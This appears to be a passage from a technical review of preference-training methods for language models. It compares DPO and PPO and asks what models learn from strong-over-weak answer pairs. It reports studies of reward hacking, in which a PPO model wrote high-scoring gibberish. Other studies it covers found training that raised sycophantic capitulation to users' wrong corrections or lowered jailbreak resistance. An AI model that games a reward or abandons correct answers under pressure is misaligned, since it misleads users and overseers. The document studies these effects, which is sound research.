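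Using DPO also saves training time. DPO took 12 hours for an epoch on Alpaca, while reinforcement learning took 27 hours (3 for the reward model and 24 for PPO). This saving comes entirely from the training method, so DPO on pairs labelled by an AI judge would save the same 15 hours.

### The collapse of the RLAIF baseline

Xu and colleagues included a baseline they call RLAIF. They trained a reward model on the same strong-over-weak pairs they had used for DPO and SLiC, then ran PPO against it. They tried three weights for the penalty on drifting from the reference model and reported the best result, a win rate of 0.0% on both benchmarks against both the ChatGPT and GPT-4 baselines.

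The model trained with PPO learned to write gibberish that earned high rewards. When asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, it produced a jumble of broken words that the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for the SFT model's coherent recipe. This is reward hacking, since PPO raised the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to rely on superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

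No AI judge labelled these pairs, so the run compares PPO with DPO on source-based labels and does not test AI feedback. If anything, it is evidence against source-based labels, because a reward model trained on them rated nonsense above a usable recipe. DPO is less exposed to such errors because it learns only from the given pairs, while PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforces whatever the reward model overrates.

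The run also provides little evidence about PPO in general. The starting model for PPO is unclear, because the results table lists the pretrained LLaMA while the text describes the SFT model. Kim and colleagues had also already made PPO work with similar labels. Human evaluators preferred their PPO model to their SFT model in 37.5% of comparisons, called 36.3% ties, and preferred the SFT model in the remaining 26% or so.

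Filtering may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues found that their raw labels were often wrong, which made reward modelling unstable. They removed evasive answers and many pairs with a short chosen answer. They also dropped pairs whose label conflicted with the scores of another reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Xu and colleagues describe no such filtering. With all the filters, Kim and colleagues' reward model agreed with human preferences on 65.2% of test pairs. Without the filter for evasiveness and length, it agreed on 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer (59.4%). The Stack Exchange model was in effect a judge, so ALMoST's labels were not based purely on the source of each answer.

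They did run PPO with two ready-made reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chat project. This time the answers were coherent, but the two resulting models each won only 36.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the ChatGPT baseline. PPO had started from that baseline, so training made the model worse. They suggest that the reward models did not generalize to these prompts, and conclude that reinforcement learning takes substantial effort to get right, whereas DPO worked without much tuning.

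Later comparisons support the point about effort but not the idea that PPO is inferior. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the pair-construction paper, examined which settings PPO depends on. On a set of introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate reached 44.4% after three changes: rescaling PPO's estimates of how much better or worse each answer was than expected, using larger batches, and gradually updating the reference model. On dialogue data labelled by people, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties.

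DPO can collapse too, so either algorithm can score zero when the set-up is wrong for it. On harder programming problems, the same team's DPO model solved 0.0% and often wrote meaningless code, while the PPO model solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%.

Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute DPO's problems to pairs that differ from the model's own outputs. In their example with three possible answers, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and A is preferred to B in the only training pair. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, even if A then has a probability of 0.1 and C has 0.9. The PPO objective prevents this because its penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps C's probability at zero. Strong-over-weak pairs carry this risk when other models wrote both answers. One remedy is to run SFT on similar answers first. In the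 team's safety experiments, this raised the share of safe responses after DPO from 55.4% to 71.8%, though PPO reached 99.5% without it.

With more ordinary data, the gap between DPO and PPO is small. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both algorithms on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, with gains in coding and safety and a loss in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, since the average score with DPO alone ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The 0.0% baseline therefore looks like a failed run rather than a measure of what PPO can do.

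### Source-based against judge-based labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept the answers in RLCD's pairs fixed and changed only how they were labeled. In one version the prompts determined the labels, and in the other the LLaMA model that had written the answers later judged them. GPT-4 then compared the models trained on each version. The table shows how often it preferred the model trained on prompt-based labels.

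| Task | LLaMA-7B writes and judges | LLaMA-30B writes and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

Automatic labels were much better than a weak judge's, but most of their advantage disappeared with a larger judge, whose labels were clearly better on story outlines. Both judges were pretrained models without post-training, and today's judges are far more capable. The experiment used PPO and prompt-based labels, so it supports only the general conclusion that whether to use automatic labels instead of a judge's depends on how good the judge is.

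In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested strong-over-weak pairs with DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already post-trained Meta model, on pairs for 32,000 prompts. In the "Stronger Preferred" dataset, the chosen answer came from GPT-4-turbo and the rejected answer from Llama itself. In the judged dataset, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. They tested the model on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41% before this training. The table gives the change in points for the best of 18 checkpoints.

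| Training | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on Stronger Preferred pairs | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| DPO on judged pairs of Llama's own answers | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| SFT on the stronger model's answers | +2.45 | +5.05 |

None of the 18 checkpoints in the first row matched the original model, even though picking the best checkpoint inflates every method's score. The SFT result shows that the stronger model's answers were worth learning from, but contrasting them with Llama's own answers made the model worse. This is the reverse of the Orca result, where DPO did better than SFT on the same GPT-4 answers.

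Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4-turbo is much stronger than Llama. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the many irrelevant differences between the two answers, because DPO can lower its loss by learning any of them. To test this, they had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to Llama's answers and marked the revised version as chosen, again with no judge. The two answers in a pair now shared 43% of their tokens on average, up from 24%. DPO on these pairs gained 0.55 and 5.05 points, and a loss they designed themselves gained 7.65 and 5.95. Labels assigned without a judge can therefore be useful, provided that the two answers differ in little besides quality.

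In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in safety training. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 pairs built in different ways. For every model, the methods' average scores on five general benchmarks were within 2 percentage points of each other. These benchmarks may be poor at distinguishing the methods, because they mostly test knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO barely changed scores for factual knowledge, whichever dataset they used.

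The safety results were very different. Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five harmfulness ratings. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decides the label | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
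| Larger open model | Model's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| From the dataset | From the dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Directly pairing a stronger model's answers with those of the model being trained gave poor results for all six models. Ranking the trained model's own answers with a reward model gave the best results, and using a reward model to choose from many models' answers fell in between. The full results don't include scores for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether direct pairing made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

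The first row of the table suggests that the problem was not specific to the stronger model's answers, because human-preferred answers did just as badly when paired with the model's own. Wang and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and that DPO's loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learns to recognize a style instead of learning to refuse harmful requests. They could not identify which feature of the answers the model was relying on. Matching the answers' average lengths lowered one model's attack success rate only from 51% to 49%, and controlling for formatting or relevance did not lower it.

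Neither study isolates the effect of the label, because replacing the source-based label with a judge's verdict also meant taking the chosen answer from the model in training instead of a stronger one. D'Oosterlinck et al. and Wang et al. also took the rejected answers from the model in training, so DPO pushed each model away from its own usual way of writing. In the 2023 experiments, Xu et al. took them from InstructGPT or ChatGPT, and pushing LLaMA or Orca away from another model's text may do less damage.

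In another of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' datasets, other models wrote both answers in each pair, as in the 2023 experiments, but a judge had labelled them. About 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, yet DPO still raised scores by 1.10 and 4.30 points at its best checkpoints. Pairs written entirely by other models can therefore help even a model that is already well trained, at least when a judge has labelled them.

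## What does a model learn from strong-over-weak pairs?

What a model learns from source-based labels depends on how the strong and weak models differ, and they differ in many ways besides quality. A short derivation shows how DPO would treat all these differences under ideal conditions, and experiments since 2025 show how much of this happens in practice.

### The ideal outcome

Let $S(y|x)$ be the probability that the stronger model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $W(y|x)$ the same for the weaker model. Take two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. The pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $S(a|x)W(b|x)$, and the reverse pair with probability $S(b|x)W(a|x)$. Among all pairs made of these two answers, the share with $a$ chosen is therefore

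$$\frac{S(a|x)W(b|x)}{S(a|x)W(b|x)+S(b|x)W(a|x)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{S(a|x)}{W(a|x)}-\log\frac{S(b|x)}{W(b|x)}\right)$$

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the actual shares, so the reward that best fits the labels is $\log(S/W)$, plus a constant for each prompt. Setting this equal to DPO's own reward, $\beta\log(P_\theta/P_{\text{ref}})$, gives the model that DPO would ideally reach:

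$$P^*(y|x) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{S(y|x)}{W(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result differently. The formula has no term for quality, so DPO favours any trait that is more common in S's answers than in W's, whether it is correct arithmetic or frequent use of bullet points.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, two models that answer independently and could each produce any answer the other could, and a model in training that is flexible enough to fit the result. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) likewise assumes full overlap and enough data to cover the space of answers. Real datasets usually have one pair per prompt, so the model has to generalize from the traits of the answers it sees. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its endpoint.

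Suppose S and W differ only in that S uses lists in 60% of its answers and W in 30%. The ratio $S/W$ is then 2 for answers with a list and about 0.57 for answers without one. If the reference model uses lists half the time and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal model uses them 78% of the time, more often than S does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the 2023 experiments, it would use them almost always. DPO's target therefore usually lies beyond S, in the direction away from W. Pan and colleagues point out, however, that the target is exactly S if the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1.

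### Learning from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on pairs of answers that differ in quality can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes. The paper calls this delta learning.

One experiment measured how many sections with bold headings a model wrote per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. After SFT on answers with three sections, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more headings, but not when to stop. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1.

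Their main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had undergone SFT but not preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe takes answers from many strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

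| Training data for DPO | Chosen model's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's GPT-4o-judged pairs | various models | 63.0 |

Training on the best pairing of small models matched training on the judged data. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.2 to 36.1, which accounts for about a third of the gain, but the other ten benchmarks also improved by 4.4 points on average. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's own judged data.

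Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a score of 62.9, slightly lower than training on the size-based labels. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than most because both training runs used the same answers.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5 and measured the gap between two models as the difference in their average ratings. Students improved more with larger gaps, up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse than it had been before DPO. In those two runs, both the chosen and the rejected answers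 became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, making the rejected one less likely discourages good behaviour.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space that separates two classes. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and those of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. Training moves the student, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the truth whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves at first if

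$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where each $e$ is the part of a model's direction, scaled to length one, that lies at right angles to the truth. The left side is the useful signal. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random errors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the right side is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, however, and then the result gives less reassurance.

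The developers of Olmo 3, a later family of open models from the same institute, used the idea for part of their data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the mix for the 7-billion-parameter model: 125,000 pairs with a Qwen3-32B response chosen over a Qwen3-0.6B response, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

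### The gap or the chosen answer?

Pan and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to the quality of the chosen answer than to the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used a reward model to sort answers by quality. When they held the gap roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they held the chosen answers constant, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

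These results conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen answers from a model much weaker than the student gave smaller gains. The quality of chosen answers stopped mattering much only once the model writing them was about as good as the student, and some of Pan and colleagues' lower-quality answers may have been below that level. The benchmark matters too. The same improvements in chosen answers raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Even Pan and colleagues' pairs in which a low-quality answer was chosen over the worst one doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, from 12.7 to 25.8, which fits delta learning.

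*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's answers chosen and s1-3B's rejected, improved Nemotron-8B's reasoning about as much as pairs of correct over incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B answers alone made the model worse. When the rejected answers still came from s1-3B and the chosen answers came from stronger and stronger models, maths scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose.

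Lee and colleagues also tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct, using answers that Nemotron-4B had written to 3,500 maths problems. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% with correct-over-incorrect pairs and to 71.9% with pairs of two wrong answers. Even preferring incorrect to correct answers helped a little. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if one model wrote both wrong answers and the choice between them was random, S and W are the same and the ideal DPO update is no change. The 0.8-point gain would then have to come from chance or a side effect of training, so it is weak evidence that the student learns from a gap between S and W.

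### When the writers' habits predict the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) that training on answers from a single pair of models worked much worse than training on data judged by a language model. They kept the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT and replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original judged data raised the student's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Five single pairings changed it by −0.9 to +0.7 points, averaging −0.1. Across six other students, preferring Qwen3-4B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's helped three and hurt three, while the judged data helped all six.

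Their explanation is that a fixed pair of writers makes superficial traits informative about the label. Let $p_S$ and $p_W$ be the shares of each model's answers that have some trait. Someone who sees only that trait, and guesses at random when both answers or neither have it, identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_S - p_W|$$

In the earlier example, 60% of S's answers and 30% of W's contain lists. Only S's answer has a list in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and only W's does in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The remaining 46% are ties. Choosing the answer with a list, and guessing on ties, therefore predicts the label 42% + 23% = 65% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce this figure. Using a pool of models can reduce it, because the model that uses more lists will sometimes be on the rejected side.

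Real pairs can be much easier to tell apart. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of two pairings, using 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and LaTeX boxes. It separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pairing and 100% for the other. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance.) They picked one of the two pairings as an extreme example. They did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence linking style to poor results is indirect.

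As an indirect test, they ranked nine models by benchmark scores and built pairs from their answers without judging each answer individually. The table shows the change in each student's average score.

| Student | Average single pairing | Best single pairing | Nine models | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
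| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The pool beat the average single pairing for three of the four students, but it beat the best single pairing for only two, both by small margins. The choice of pairing therefore matters about as much as the number of models. Most of the pool's advantage came from IFEval, an instruction-following test that was also one of the three benchmarks used to rank the nine models.

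Mixing pairs from different sources doesn't always help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several families of weak models. Training on all the pairs together gave worse results than the best single pairing. Training a separate LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the model) for each pairing and then merging the adapters beat the best single pairing by 2.1 points on reasoning benchmarks.

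Several differences in set-up could explain why Geng and colleagues succeeded where Curci and colleagues mostly did not.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Two SFT models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion |
| Number of pairs | About 265,000 | 128,000 |
| Length in the first or best pairing | Chosen answers shorter on average (709 against 777 tokens) | Chosen answer longer in 82% of pairs |
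| Benchmarks | 11, including AlpacaEval 2 | 4 or 7, without AlpacaEval 2 |

Length is a plausible factor, since a student trained on pairs that prefer Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B could mostly learn to write more. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen answers in the OLMo 2 pairings were not longer and those pairings still failed on OLMo2-1B-SFT. The students' size may also matter. Both models in a pairing such as Gemma2 27B over 9B are far stronger than a one-billion-parameter student, and Geng and colleagues also saw harm in that situation.

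Learning rates also complicate the comparison. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged students trained on single pairings, so they tried lower rates for that data. Some of the near-zero changes may come from models that training barely altered. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

### Traits that no single pair shows

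The student may also learn differences that are harder to spot in the data than formatting. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, training on their best pairing lowered the student's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, was itself less resistant than the model that wrote the rejected ones (57.6 against 71.1), and Geng and colleagues suspect the student learned this difference too. Tülu 3's judged data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so the pairing was probably responsible for only part of the drop.

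Blank and colleagues studied a different trait, the tendency to give in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after later reinforcement learning.

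The Qwen3 pairs were mostly responsible. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21%, while the Qwen3 pairs alone gave 35% or 38% (the paper reports both figures). Tülu 3 showed the same pattern. Its official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11% to 7%, but the rate rose to 27% when Blank and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with Qwen3-32B's and the rejected answers with Qwen3-0.6B's.

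Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The student's rate therefore ended up far above that of the model it was supposed to learn from, much as in the list example. Across 15 students trained on different pairings, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). In the OLMo 2 family, the 7B model gives in more often than the 32B model, and preferring the 7B model's answers produced the more compliant student (18% against 12%), so size itself was not the cause.

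The training data contained no overt examples of the assistant wrongly giving in to a user's correction. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn, and only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact. A language model's ratings of every pair showed slightly less agreement with the user in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

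The derivation doesn't fully explain this, because it works prompt by prompt and so predicts nothing about a kind of conversation that is almost absent from the data. The student must have generalized from other differences between the Qwen3 models, but Blank and colleagues did not identify which ones.

Blank and colleagues tried filtering out the pairs that pushed the model hardest towards the behaviour, which they found by comparing its internal activations before and after DPO. Removing as many as 60,000 of these pairs did not reduce the behaviour, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work by other researchers. The rate of the behaviour also rose steadily with the amount of data, from 14% after 10,000 random Qwen3 pairs to 31% after 75,000. These results suggest that many pairs across the dataset each contribute a little to the behaviour.

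The contrast seems to matter more than the chosen answers. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other preference losses produced at least as much as DPO. Reversing the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred, cut the rate to 0.6%. It also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, the source of the questions, from 56% to 39%, partly because 21% of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

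The size of the problem depends on how the user pushes back. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO.
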